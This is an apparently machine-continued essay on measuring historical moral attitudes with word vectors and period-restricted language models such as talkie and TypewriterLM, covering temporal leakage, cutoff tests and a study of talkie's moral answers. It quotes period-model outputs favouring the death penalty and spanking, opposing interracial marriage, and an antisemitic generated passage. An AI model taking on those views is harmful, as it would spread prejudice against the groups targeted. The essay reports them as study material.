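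Xie and colleagues ran a shuffled control on their finding about abstract nouns, with 1,000 random reorderings of the decades. This shows that the effect is unlikely to come from random variation between decades. But the control shuffles finished scores, not text, so it would destroy a trend caused by the growth of the corpus just as it would a real one, and it can't distinguish the two. To distinguish them, one can shuffle the text across decades, keeping each decade at its original size, and then train new vectors. If the curve still rises, the rise comes from the amount of text. One can also cut every decade to the same size, as Dubossarsky and colleagues did with their yearly samples.

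A list of a word's nearest neighbours can also mislead if it comes from a single training run. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) trained 50 sets of vectors on each of several collections, resampling the documents each time so that some appeared twice and others not at all. In opinions from a United States appeals court, the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" included "viability" and "abortion" in one run, and "incarceration" and "visit" in another. No word made the top ten in all seven runs they list, so a scholar with only one of these runs could have been misled about how judges think of pregnancy.

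The court opinions contain about 20 million words, and the average decade of COHA contains about 24 million. Long documents such as court opinions make the problem worse, so results from COHA may be somewhat more stable, but claims about individual neighbours in it deserve the same suspicion. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over many such samples, which gave stable results in every case they tested, and reporting the spread. Researchers can do this with COHA but not properly with Google Books, because the published n-gram counts don't show which book each n-gram came from.

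### Condemning a wrong and discussing it

One difficulty would remain even with a perfectly stable vector for a word that never changed its meaning. Consider three invented sentences:

1. "Slavery is a cruel sin."
2. "Parliament received a report on slavery and cruelty in Jamaica."
3. "Those who call slavery cruel have never seen a plantation."

A text that condemns slavery as cruel, one that reports that charge and one that defends slavery against it all bring "slavery" closer to the words for cruelty. Similarly, texts for and against women doctors both bring "woman" closer to "doctor". This difficulty is more basic than the others because more text and better seed words don't solve it.

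Ramezani and colleagues tried to separate moral judgement from how often a word appears near moral terms. They compared HistMoral's moral relevance scores, which estimate what a word would have brought to people's minds, with a simpler score for that frequency. The correlation was 0.53 over all words and periods, but only 0.08 among 135 disease words and 0.04 among 54 names of political figures, neither of which differs significantly from zero. They take this as evidence that their scores capture moral judgement. The correlations do show that the two scores measure different things, but not which is closer to what people thought. Disease words also nearly all score high for moral relevance, and a correlation within such a narrow range would be weak anyway.

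Another of their results suggests that the scores still depend partly on how much people are arguing about a topic. In the New York Times, the moral relevance of political topics such as the economy and education was higher in presidential election years and fell afterwards. The data cover only five elections. Still, the pattern is more likely to come from campaigns, which temporarily fill the newspaper with moral language, than from Americans' moral convictions about education rising and falling every four years.

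### Having a language model read the passages

A modern language model, like a human reader, can easily tell the three sentences about slavery apart. A researcher could have such a model classify every passage in a corpus that mentions slavery by whether the author condemns it, defends it or only reports on it. The curve would then show the share of passages that condemn slavery, which is much easier to interpret than a distance between vectors.

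Some recent work partly addresses the problem. Preniqi and colleagues used language models to score song lyrics for each virtue and vice. HistMoral also uses a language model, but it averages over all the sentences containing a word, so it still combines condemnations and defences of the same practice.

Having a model read passages would remove several of the problems above. The model can use the rest of the sentence to tell whether "gay" means cheerful or has its later sense. The question put to the model replaces the seed words, so researchers should vary its wording as they would vary a seed list. The results also no longer depend on vectors trained from scratch on the small amount of text available from an early decade.

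Reading passages would not reduce the problem of the mix of books. It would make the problem worse in one respect, because it rules out the largest collection, Google Books, which gives the public only fragments of up to five words. That limit is one reason Ramezani and colleagues chose COHA.

A model trained on modern writing also brings in modern meanings and judgements, a problem that locally trained vectors don't have. Antoniak and Mimno preferred vectors trained only on the corpus under study because a pretrained model might introduce outside information. A present-day model may miss a euphemism that readers in 1840 understood, or label a conventional phrase of piety as sincere conviction. It may also classify a famous abolitionist's speech by reputation rather than content. If it makes more such mistakes with older text, the mistakes alone will produce a trend. A model trained only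 on text from the period would bring in less hindsight, but its makers would have to show that it can follow the instructions.

As a control, historians classify a random sample of passages from every decade by hand, without seeing the model's answers, and the researchers report their agreement with the model for each decade separately. A single figure for the whole corpus is not enough, because good results for the 1990s can hide bad ones for the 1830s.

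### What a credible study reports

No study needs to rule out every conceivable objection, but a reader should expect to find the following:

- results from several corpora that differ in content, such as COHA and the second version of Google's fiction collection
- the same curve for shuffled text, with the spread over repeated training runs
- results for several seed lists, all printed in full, or for several wordings of the question if a language model reads the passages
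- a check against records outside the corpus, such as opinion surveys, votes, court sentences or, for occupations, the census

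## How is a language model confined to one period?

Developers confine a language model to one period by training it from scratch on text from before a cutoff. Tuning a modern model on old text doesn't work, because the model keeps what it has learned about later times. Training from scratch works fairly well for facts. In one test, the best period-restricted model could give the year and correct details of about a third of the events from before its cutoff and almost none from after it. But every filter lets some later text through, and developers often use a modern model to teach theirs to hold a conversation. Either could bring in later values, which are much harder to detect than later facts.

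### Why tuning a modern model is not enough

A language model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training from scratch starts with random parameters, so the model learns only from the training text. Tuning starts with the parameters of an already trained model and adjusts them on a smaller set of texts. Tuning a modern model on old books can teach it to write like them, but its parameters still hold what it learned earlier about two world wars and the end of slavery.

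MonadGPT is a modern model tuned in this way. Liu (2026) says in *Lüshi-1840*, a paper on a model of classical Chinese, that MonadGPT therefore has no real cutoff. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget that the Second World War followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, and they trained their own model, Ranke-4B, from scratch. They also describe a project that has a modern model answer as if from a set date and checks its answers for anachronisms. The project's team now also plans to train a base model on old text.

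Checking the answers is even less likely to work for moral questions. A checker can easily catch a mention of penicillin in an answer that is supposed to come from 1850. But plenty of people condemned slavery in 1850, so when an answer condemns it, the checker can't tell whether the model learned that view from them or from modern writers.

### How talkie's makers built it

Levine and colleagues set talkie's cutoff at the end of 1930 because works published through that date are in the public domain in the United States. They used mainly English text because checking old documents requires knowing them well, and English is their native language. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

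The main danger is temporal leakage, in which information from after the cutoff enters the training text. Library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date, and a new edition of an old book may contain a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues therefore built a classifier that looks for anachronistic n-grams, or short runs of words, and used it to remove suspect documents. It classifies each document as a whole, so a brief modern footnote in a long Victorian book could presumably remain in the training text.

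*Wieszcz-XIX* describes such a filter in more detail and shows why it is hard to get right. Szymon Kocur, who built the Polish models, searched for words that were very unlikely to appear before 1919. "Hitler" and "Gestapo" were safe choices, but "Stalin" wasn't, because the press of 1914 used it as an ordinary surname. Late dates could also mislead, since scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an old encyclopedia, and a report from 1908 mentioned a loan running until 1968. Kocur therefore removed a document for its dates only if it also used the newer Polish spelling, such as *komisja* for the older *komisya*. Some later text still remained, including eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. He estimates that later text from the literary library he used makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus.

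Scanning errors also make training less efficient. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every text had to be transcribed from paper, usually by optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of a page into text. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, one sentence begins "J)ecause of the great Lion". Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts, using the same amount of computing. Averaged over 63 tests, models trained on ordinary OCR text learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning up the errors with simple automatic rules raised this to about 70%.

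Modern AI systems read old pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the transcription. Levine and colleagues are building their own OCR system, which is meant to be accurate without adding modern facts.

Their filter did not catch everything. When they asked an earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion version also picked up some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

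Yet the leaked knowledge doesn't always show in talkie's answers. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks ...* reports answers that no second world war was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", and that steamships would take ten days between London and New York in 2026. Such answers can't prove that a model's training text contained nothing from after its cutoff.

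### A modern twin for comparison

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing as talkie, but on text from the web. A difference between the two base models should therefore come from their training text.

The twin did better on standard tests on average. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

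The twin would be a good control for moral questions, since researchers could give both models the same sentence and compare how they continue it. But in late May 2026, talkie's page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offered the twin only as a base model, with no conversational version. If the conversational talkie and a present-day chatbot disagree about marriage, the cause could be the era of their training text or their post-training. The project had also released no datasets, so outsiders couldn't search the training text for leaks.

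### Teaching talkie to converse

Post-training can also cause leakage. Developers usually tune a base model on ready-made question-and-answer examples, but these would have taught talkie modern facts and modern expectations about how an assistant should behave.

Levine and colleagues first used old reference works, whose regular layout makes them easy to turn into instructions and responses. These included an etiquette manual from 1859 and a letter-writing manual from 1900. The model's conversational style therefore began as that of an adviser from the period, which may matter for moral questions, since etiquette manuals tell people how to behave.

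The next stage was direct preference optimization. Talkie wrote answers to a wide range of prompts, such as requests to summarize a document, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how well they followed the instructions. Training then shifted talkie toward the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones. On prompts that Levine and colleagues had kept out of training, the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, they had a second modern model, Claude Opus 4.6, hold conversations with talkie, selected the better ones, and trained talkie on them.

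In the preference stage, the modern judge wrote none of the answers, so it could hardly teach talkie a new fact. But its preferences determined which of talkie's habits became stronger. During this stage, the 7-billion version began writing in "listicles", the numbered lists common on the web. Moral tone could shift in the same way. If Claude gave lower marks to replies that expressed contempt for other races, the conversational talkie would express less contempt than its training text does, even though the judge was supposed to rate only how well it followed instructions. The announcement reports no test for such an effect. The final stage is even riskier because its conversations contain a modern model's own words.

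Levine and colleagues hope to replace the modern judge with a period-restricted base model once they have one that is good enough. In April 2026 they were training a larger model, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. In mid-September their online announcement still described the model as planned, so they seem to have missed that date. They also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

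### TypewriterLM and its period answers

A team led from the University of Waterloo and University College London presented TypewriterLM, a smaller model with stricter post-training, in *A Language Model from 1913*. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English dated between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98% of this text comes from books in Harvard's library, and the rest includes British parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of the Old Bailey trials. The team removed library stamps, web addresses and other traces of later handling. The vocabulary of the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also came only from the old text.

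TypewriterLM's training text ends in 1913, but its answers don't reflect 1913 specifically, because most of the text is from the nineteenth century and training blends all of it together. When the developers asked it what words meant, it described a "train" as carriages behind a locomotive but a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. For "matches", it gave the act of matching rather than the things that light a fire. Its moral answers may likewise mix attitudes from different decades. Word vectors trained on a single decade don't have this problem.

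For TypewriterLM's post-training, the developers required every word of an answer to come from a passage written before 1914, except for small grammatical words such as "the" and limited corrections of spelling and scanning errors. A program checked each answer and rejected any that broke the rule. The developers first made 1,000 question-and-answer pairs under this rule and added 30 longer dialogues, half of them from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864. They then trained the model itself to write a suitable question for any given answer, which produced another 287,860 pairs.

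Modern models still had a part in this. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, which people then reviewed, and language models also judged which pairs were good enough to keep. Modern preferences could therefore have influenced which pairs were kept, but not the wording of the answers. This is a considerable improvement on talkie's post-training, and the loss of ability seems modest. The version trained on the larger set did not differ significantly from the conversational talkie on three of four measures of instruction following, although the test had only 263 prompts. The version trained on the small set did significantly worse on all four.

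GPT-1900 is another English model, but its developer made the opposite choice and tuned it on answers that modern models had written freely. A moral opinion from its conversational version is therefore much weaker evidence about the nineteenth century than a continuation from its base version.

TypewriterLM has leaks too, and its developers traced two of them to a likely source. The library's date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began. The leak about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 apparently came from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. The leak about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 apparently came from the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789.

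The second leak matters more for moral research. The passage that the developers found credits Martin Luther King Jr. and the civil rights movement with the new laws. An early version of TypewriterLM gave an answer that included both the correct date of the act and a favourable judgement, that the act had "expanded freedom of choice". The developers acknowledge that their tests could miss later social values in the training text, because finding them would require prompting the model for specific answers and judging those answers.

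### Testing a cutoff by surprise

A base model gives a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can measure how well it predicts a description of an event. The less probable the description, the more "surprising" it is to the model. If a model has learned nothing from text written after 1930, descriptions of later events should, on average, be more surprising to it than descriptions of earlier ones.

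The usual unit is bits per byte. If a description $x$ consists of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and takes up $B$ bytes of storage, or roughly one byte for each English letter, its surprise is

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Dividing by the number of bytes allows a fair comparison between long and short descriptions, and between models that split words into tokens differently.

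Levine and colleagues applied this test to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, particularly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. TypewriterLM's developers ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for the years 1700 to 2025. They compared several models, with these results for the base versions where a model has more than one:

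| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, earlier events | Bits per byte, later events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.19 |

For talkie, the difference is 0.47 bits per byte. Over a 100-byte description, that adds up to 47 bits, which makes the later description about a hundred trillion times less probable than the earlier one.

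Descriptions of recent events might be harder to predict whatever a model's cutoff, for instance because they contain more unusual names, and this could explain some of the difference. The developers therefore ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta that was presumably trained on text about nearly all the events. Its surprise stayed roughly flat from decade to decade and fell slightly for recent events, which makes it much more likely that the cutoffs explain the rise in the other models. The ratios can't be used to rank the models by how clean their training text was, because each model has a different set of later events. A weak model that predicts everything badly may also show little difference between the two sets.

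Liu builds the modern control into the measure. His model, Lüshi-1840, has an intended cutoff of 1840, and the test text is a history of the Qing dynasty that Chinese historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. For a set of passages $S$, let $h(S)$ be the average number of bits per character that a model needs. Liu divides the figure for Lüshi-1840 by the figure for a modern model:

$$r(S) = \frac{h_{\text{Lüshi}}(S)}{h_{\text{modern}}(S)}$$

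Lüshi-1840 needed about 4% fewer bits than the modern model Qwen2.5-7B for events up to 1820 ($r$ = 0.958) and 33% more for events after 1840 ($r$ = 1.326). The ratio of the later $r$ to the earlier one is 1.38, with a 95% interval from 1.33 to 1.44. When Liu replaced Lüshi-1840 with other modern general-purpose models, the ratio was about 1.00.

However, $r$ rose gradually, and the rise began before 1840. It was 0.95 for the 1790s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s. The court chronicles that supplied most of Liu's Qing text stop at 1820, so the training text contained little about the next two decades. In a smaller experiment, adding later court records to the training text reduced the ratio of later to earlier events from 1.33 to 1.16. The test therefore measures how well the training text covers each year, but does not establish a precise cutoff.

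An average over thousands of passages also fails to detect small leaks, because it will barely change if a model was trained on a few late books. Liu knew from searching his corpus that it still contained some material from after 1840, including at least four whole books, but none of his tests on the model revealed it. A few late books on slavery or the position of women could still affect the model's answers to moral questions.

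*Wieszcz-XIX* tests vocabulary directly by putting older and newer words into matching sentences. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words from the period. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. This is good evidence that the model had seen little modern vocabulary, but the test can miss modern attitudes because a writer can express them entirely in old words.

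### Asking about later events

Researchers can look for individual leaks by asking the model about later events. In the test that TypewriterLM's developers designed, each question describes an event and asks what happened and in what year. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern model from Google, grades the answers. The strict standard requires the right year and correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard requires only some correct information beyond the question. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest leakage:

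| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, conversational | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Talkie gives the strongest evidence that a cutoff can work. Under the strict standard, its answers were correct for more than a third of the earlier events and for none of the 1,025 later ones. Even under the relaxed standard, it succeeded on only about nine later events, and some of those may be guesses, since the question describes what happened.

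TimeCapsuleLLM couldn't answer questions about events before or after its cutoff, so its perfect record on later events is almost no evidence that it is confined to its period. A model's failure to answer questions about later events can count as evidence only if the model can reproduce facts from its training text.

The test also misses some leaks. Talkie's makers report that it has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations, yet it scored zero under the strict standard. The questions cover only events that Gemini could explain and date, so they leave out obscure events that appeared in a leaked volume.

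### Other models and the limits of small corpora

Developers have trained similar models in other languages and for other periods. *Claudius Purus 110M* describes the most extreme case, a model that learned only from texts composed before the Common Era. The figures for the four English models below come from *A Language Model from 1913* and *Wieszcz-XIX*:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Language | Cutoff |
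|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | English | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 2026 | 47, 107 and 349 million | Polish | 1918 |
| GPT-1900 | 2026 | 3.29 billion | English | 1900 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 2026 | 340 million | English (Victorian Britain) | 1899 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 2025 | 1.2 billion (largest version) | English (London) | 1875 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 2026 | 983 million | Classical Chinese | 1840 intended, nearer 1820 in effect |
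| Claudius Purus | 2026 | 111 million | Six ancient languages, including Greek, Latin and Akkadian | Start of the Common Era |

The training text for Lüshi-1840 was difficult to date because the open collections of old Chinese books have no publication dates. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus mostly stopped at 1644 but contained scattered material from the twentieth century. Liu then had a modern language model date more than 9,600 books from their titles, categories and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs with obvious signs of later origin. The modern model only supplied labels, so none of its writing entered the training text. After these deletions, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes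 by an editor from 1924.

Small models are cheap to build. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, trained a model with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900 for about $80, and the training of Claudius Purus cost about $2. The limit on these models is the amount of surviving text. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Talkie has exactly that ratio. TypewriterLM has only about 7.5 tokens per parameter, so its developers trained it on the corpus more than two and a half times over. Claudius Purus had 25.85 million tokens in total, enough by the same rule for about 1.3 million parameters, far fewer than it has. Its developer can't add much more because hardly any other suitable text survives.

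Training on the same text again is a poor substitute for having more of it. In Kocur's experiments, making the model larger helped about twice as much as a second pass through the same data, but a larger model needs more text. This need for text also makes it hard to train a separate language model for each decade, as researchers do with word vectors. Ranke-4B has versions with different cutoffs, but the cutoff for the 1946 version also allows every text from before 1913. Differences between two such models would therefore show what the later text added, and could understate how much attitudes had changed.

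A small corpus affects a model's knowledge more than its writing. Claudius Purus can produce convincing Latin prose and lines of Greek that resemble Homer, but according to its documentation it has almost no understanding of the world. The English models are also weak in knowledge and reasoning. On grade-school science questions, most with four possible answers, TimeCapsuleLLM scored 30%, GPT-1900 37%, TypewriterLM 43% and talkie 56%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than talkie or TypewriterLM, scored 77%. If a small period-restricted model appears to approve of child labour, its answer may reflect a view learned from its texts, or just poor comprehension of the question.

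The wording of a question can also affect a model's answers. TypewriterLM's developers rewrote a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, putting the scenes in the style of the early nineteenth century. "Baking cookies", for example, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54% and Talkie's hardly changed. Researchers who put a modern survey question to one of the smaller models should therefore also ask it in the language of the period. Otherwise, they may mistake the model's unfamiliarity with a phrase for a different moral view.

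## What does a period-restricted model endorse?

Talkie's published answers favour the death penalty and spanking children, and predict that marriages between people of different races will fail. On ten of twelve moral questions, its answers were the opposite of a present-day model's. Yakura and colleagues made this comparison to collect talkie's moral views for an experiment on how people today picture the past. The comparison shows that a period-restricted model can give recognisably old-fashioned answers. But it used only twelve questions, which the researchers chose because people disagree about them, and a check against old opinion polls did little better than chance.

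### From a poll question to an unfinished sentence

Yakura and colleagues wanted questions that made sense both in 1930 and today, and that pollsters had asked the public. They started with about 420 question wordings from earlier surveys, including Gallup polls that first ran between the mid-1930s and 1969. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, which has questioned American adults since 1972.

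The researchers then dropped every question that didn't ask for a moral judgement, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, which is a medical question, or whether somebody went to church last week, which is about behaviour. They reworded some questions that referred to later events so that they could keep them. For example, Gallup asked in 1954 about a Supreme Court decision from that year, and the researchers changed this to ask about teaching children of different races in the same schools.

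Next they rewrote the questions as unfinished sentences, which they call stems. In 1969 Gallup asked whether sex before marriage was wrong. The stem for that question is "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is". It leaves out "wrong" so that the model has to supply the judgement.

Talkie answered as if "end a pregnancy" meant giving birth, so the researchers changed the stem to "deliberately end a pregnancy". The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* made similar mistakes. When Kocur prompted the largest one for the year Poland joined the European Union, it answered 1669 and described a union between royal houses. That mistake is easy to spot, but if talkie had praised childbirth in answer to a question about abortion, a careless researcher might have recorded an unusually liberal view of abortion.

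Forty-one questions passed the screening. The researchers chose twelve, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. The twelve cover paid work by married women, women in high political office, contraception, abortion, sex before marriage, sex between people of the same sex, openly gay teachers, interracial marriage, spanking, euthanasia, the death penalty and police permits for buying a gun.

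### How 25 answers became one

A program picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same stem can produce "justifiable" on one run and "wrong" on the next. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran each stem 25 times, without adjusting those probabilities.

In each run, the model first completed the stem with a one-word judgement. The researchers then put that word into the sentence, added "The reason is that", and let the model continue. They had tried "because", but talkie just repeated its judgement as the reason.

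The model's verdicts often repeated but its reasons rarely did, so the researchers could count answers to find the majority verdict but had to read them to choose a reason. For each stem, they used one of the model's answers, word for word, as the reference answer. It had to be coherent and give a reason that was neither empty nor circular. Among the answers that met those requirements, they looked for one that agreed with the majority and that people today could understand and might be able to guess. The published answers therefore show talkie at its most sensible and don't show how often it produced nonsense.

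They also omit the size of each majority. A 13 to 12 split would have decided the direction of the reference answer just as a 25 to 0 split would. If every run produces a verdict for or against, at least 18 of the 25 must agree before the majority is statistically distinguishable from a coin toss. Yakura and colleagues report that talkie's verdicts on euthanasia and on spanking were mixed. "Talkie approves of spanking" therefore means only that it approved more often than it disapproved.

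### Opposite sides on ten of twelve

The researchers put the same twelve stems to GPT-5.5, a recent general-purpose model from OpenAI. They print three of talkie's reference answers in full:

| Subject | Talkie's verdict | Talkie's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty for murder | justifiable | "murder is a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished" |
| Spanking a child who misbehaves | justifiable | "it prevents him from doing worse" |
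| Marriage between people of different races | unsuccessful | "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage" |

The third answer is more a prediction than a moral judgement. Somebody could expect interracial marriages to be "unsuccessful" and still think that the couple had every right to marry. The researchers had removed poll questions that asked for predictions, but talkie made one anyway. In 1930 many people argued against interracial marriage by predicting misery for the couple and their children, so the answer may well reflect how writers of the time expressed a moral objection, though we can't tell from one sentence.

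The count of ten disagreements out of twelve makes the comparison with GPT-5.5 look more even than it is. In 94 of 300 preliminary runs, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side. Yakura and colleagues then restricted its verdict to one of two sides. Some of the ten disagreements may therefore compare talkie's majority view with a view that GPT-5.5 gave only because it had to choose.

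Ten out of twelve is also not an estimate of how often the two models disagree about morality in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects. From the General Social Survey, they took the question in each subject area on which American opinion had moved most between the earliest and latest answers. A list chosen that way will naturally produce disagreement between an old model and a new one. If they had asked about theft, cruelty to a friend or breaking a promise, the two models would probably have agreed most of the time. They warn against reading the set as a neutral sample of moral topics.

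GPT-5.5's answers don't represent present-day opinion either. Many Americans still support the death penalty, so a disagreement between the two models on that subject would not show that views have changed since 1930. In the later experiment, some people who talked with GPT-5.5 thought it had a liberal bias. Part of the difference between the two models may come from politics, or from how OpenAI trained its model to answer, and have little to do with changes since 1930.

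### The check against Gallup

Because the stems came from real polls, Yakura and colleagues could compare talkie's verdicts with the public's answers. They took the oldest result for each of the eight Gallup questions and checked whether the majority agreed with talkie. It did on five of the eight. They also report the result without abortion, five of seven, because Gallup's 1962 question described a particular case and the stem is general.

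This is weak support. Coin tosses would have matched at least five of the eight polls 36% of the time, and at least five of the seven 23% of the time. The comparison with coin tosses also favors talkie, because a researcher without a model could have guessed that Americans in the 1930s would disapprove of married women taking jobs from men.

The three mismatches are not strong evidence against talkie either. Gallup began polling in 1935, and some of these questions first appeared in the 1960s. By then the public had lived through the Depression and a world war that talkie's texts hardly mention, so opinion could have moved away from where it stood in 1930. The remaining four questions come from a survey that began more than forty years after the cutoff, and the researchers left them out of the check. They treat the agreement as evidence that talkie has a plausible period voice, not as a test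 against the opinion of its own time, and that seems the most one could claim.

### Which talkie answered?

It is also unclear whether the base or the conversational version of talkie produced the verdicts. In one appendix, Yakura and colleagues describe the system that people in their experiment used as instruction-tuned. In the next, on how they collected the reference answers, they write that the historical model has no instruction tuning and can't be instructed. Both statements would be true if they used the base model for the stems and the tuned one for conversation, which they may have done but don't say. The prompts for the stems add to the confusion because they include instructions, such as a twelve-word limit, that a base model would only treat as text to continue.

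The present-day judge used in post-training may have made the conversational version's moral answers milder. If so, the base model's answers might differ from GPT-5.5's even more than the conversational version's do.

### Does talking with talkie change how people see the past?

Yakura and colleagues collected the twelve answers to study the illusion of moral decline, which the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert named in 2023. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that people consistently think others today are less kind, honest and good than people used to be. Yet people surveyed in different years gave about the same answers about the morals of their contemporaries. If morals had been declining, the later answers should have been worse.

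Mastroianni and Gilbert offer two explanations that work together. People hear more bad news than good about their contemporaries, which makes the present look bad, and they forget the bad parts of the past faster than the rest, so the past looks good. Neither explanation fits 1930 very well, because hardly anyone alive can remember it. People's impressions of that time come from what they have read, watched or heard, and talkie might change those impressions by giving them a new source.

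The researchers recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned them to talkie (121 people) or GPT-5.5 (119). Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, about 20 years ago and about 100 years ago. They learned which model they would talk to only after giving these ratings. They then chatted briefly with the model and played a guessing game, in which they saw four of the twelve stems and had three attempts at each to predict the model's verdict and its reason. They received a score after every attempt. After another short chat, they gave the same ratings again. A typical session took 22 minutes.

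The score for perceived decline is the rating for today minus the rating for the past,

$$D = r_{\text{today}} - r_{\text{past}}$$

so a negative number means that people think morals have declined. The average results were as follows:

| | Talkie, before | Talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Rating of people 20 years ago | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.45 |
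| Perceived decline over 100 years ($D$) | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

In the talkie group, $D$ rose by 0.87 points, compared with 0.08 in the GPT-5.5 group. The difference of 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15) is 0.56 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions in psychology. Yakura and colleagues registered this outcome and the sample size before they began, so they can't have picked the most favorable result afterwards. The share of people who said outright that morality counted for less today than a century ago fell from 61% to 41% with talkie, and from 54% to 50% with GPT-5.5.

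The whole change in the talkie group came from a lower opinion of people in the past. Participants' rating of people today hardly moved.

Before the conversation, both groups rated people 20 years ago slightly higher than people 100 years ago, so they believed mainly in a recent decline. Talkie has no information about the 2000s and could do little to counter that belief. After the conversation, people still rated the morals of 20 years ago about half a point above those of today, down from about 0.9. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people who had lowered their rating of 1930 adjusted their ratings for the years in between to match.

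It is unclear how far this counts as correcting a mistake. The belief in decline is an illusion only if morals did not decline, and the evidence for that doesn't go back far enough. The General Social Survey starts in 1972, and the research that Yakura and colleagues cite on cooperation between strangers starts in 1956, so neither can show whether people in the 1920s were kinder or more honest than people are now. Talkie's answers can't show it either, because a man who disapproved of interracial marriage in 1930 may or may not have been honest in business and kind to his neighbours. The researchers acknowledge that the change in how people rated the kindness and honesty of the past may have come partly from talkie's views on race, sex and women.

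The design also leaves other explanations for the effect. People knew they were talking to a model of 1930, and within minutes they rated people of about that time again, so some may have just reported their impression of talkie. The two models also differed in size, fluency and style as well as in period. Talkie's modern twin would have been a fairer control, but it would have needed a conversational version. Nobody checked whether the change lasted to the next day.

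Whatever the ratings measure, the experiment had little effect on people's own values. People who encountered talkie were more likely to say the experiment had changed how they saw the past and present, but not noticeably more likely to say it had made them reconsider their own views. Those who predicted talkie's answers well changed their ratings about as much as those who predicted them badly.

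The free conversations provide some further evidence about talkie itself that a single general question would not have revealed. People asked it whether women were equal to men, whether all races were equal and whether homosexuality was permitted. According to Yakura and colleagues, these people often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract and then judged against particular groups.

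### Prejudice with and without a prompt

To find out what a model will write when it isn't polled for its opinions, researchers have to give it ordinary openings and read how it continues them. Kocur did this in *Wieszcz-XIX* and also tried one opening that was almost certain to produce prejudice.

The model with 107 million parameters wrote the column about the Jewish tavern-keeper in response to the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia". The column added that such a man was unfit for public office. Given the same opening, the largest model, with 349 million parameters, wrote in the style of a statistical report. It stated that Jews went to school in German, not Polish, and that Galicia usually had about 700,000 foreign Jews. A few lines later it put the total number of Jews in the province at 82,000. The passage contains no open insult, but it invents a large foreign population, which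 was itself a theme of antisemitic writing, and a reader looking only for hostile words would miss this.

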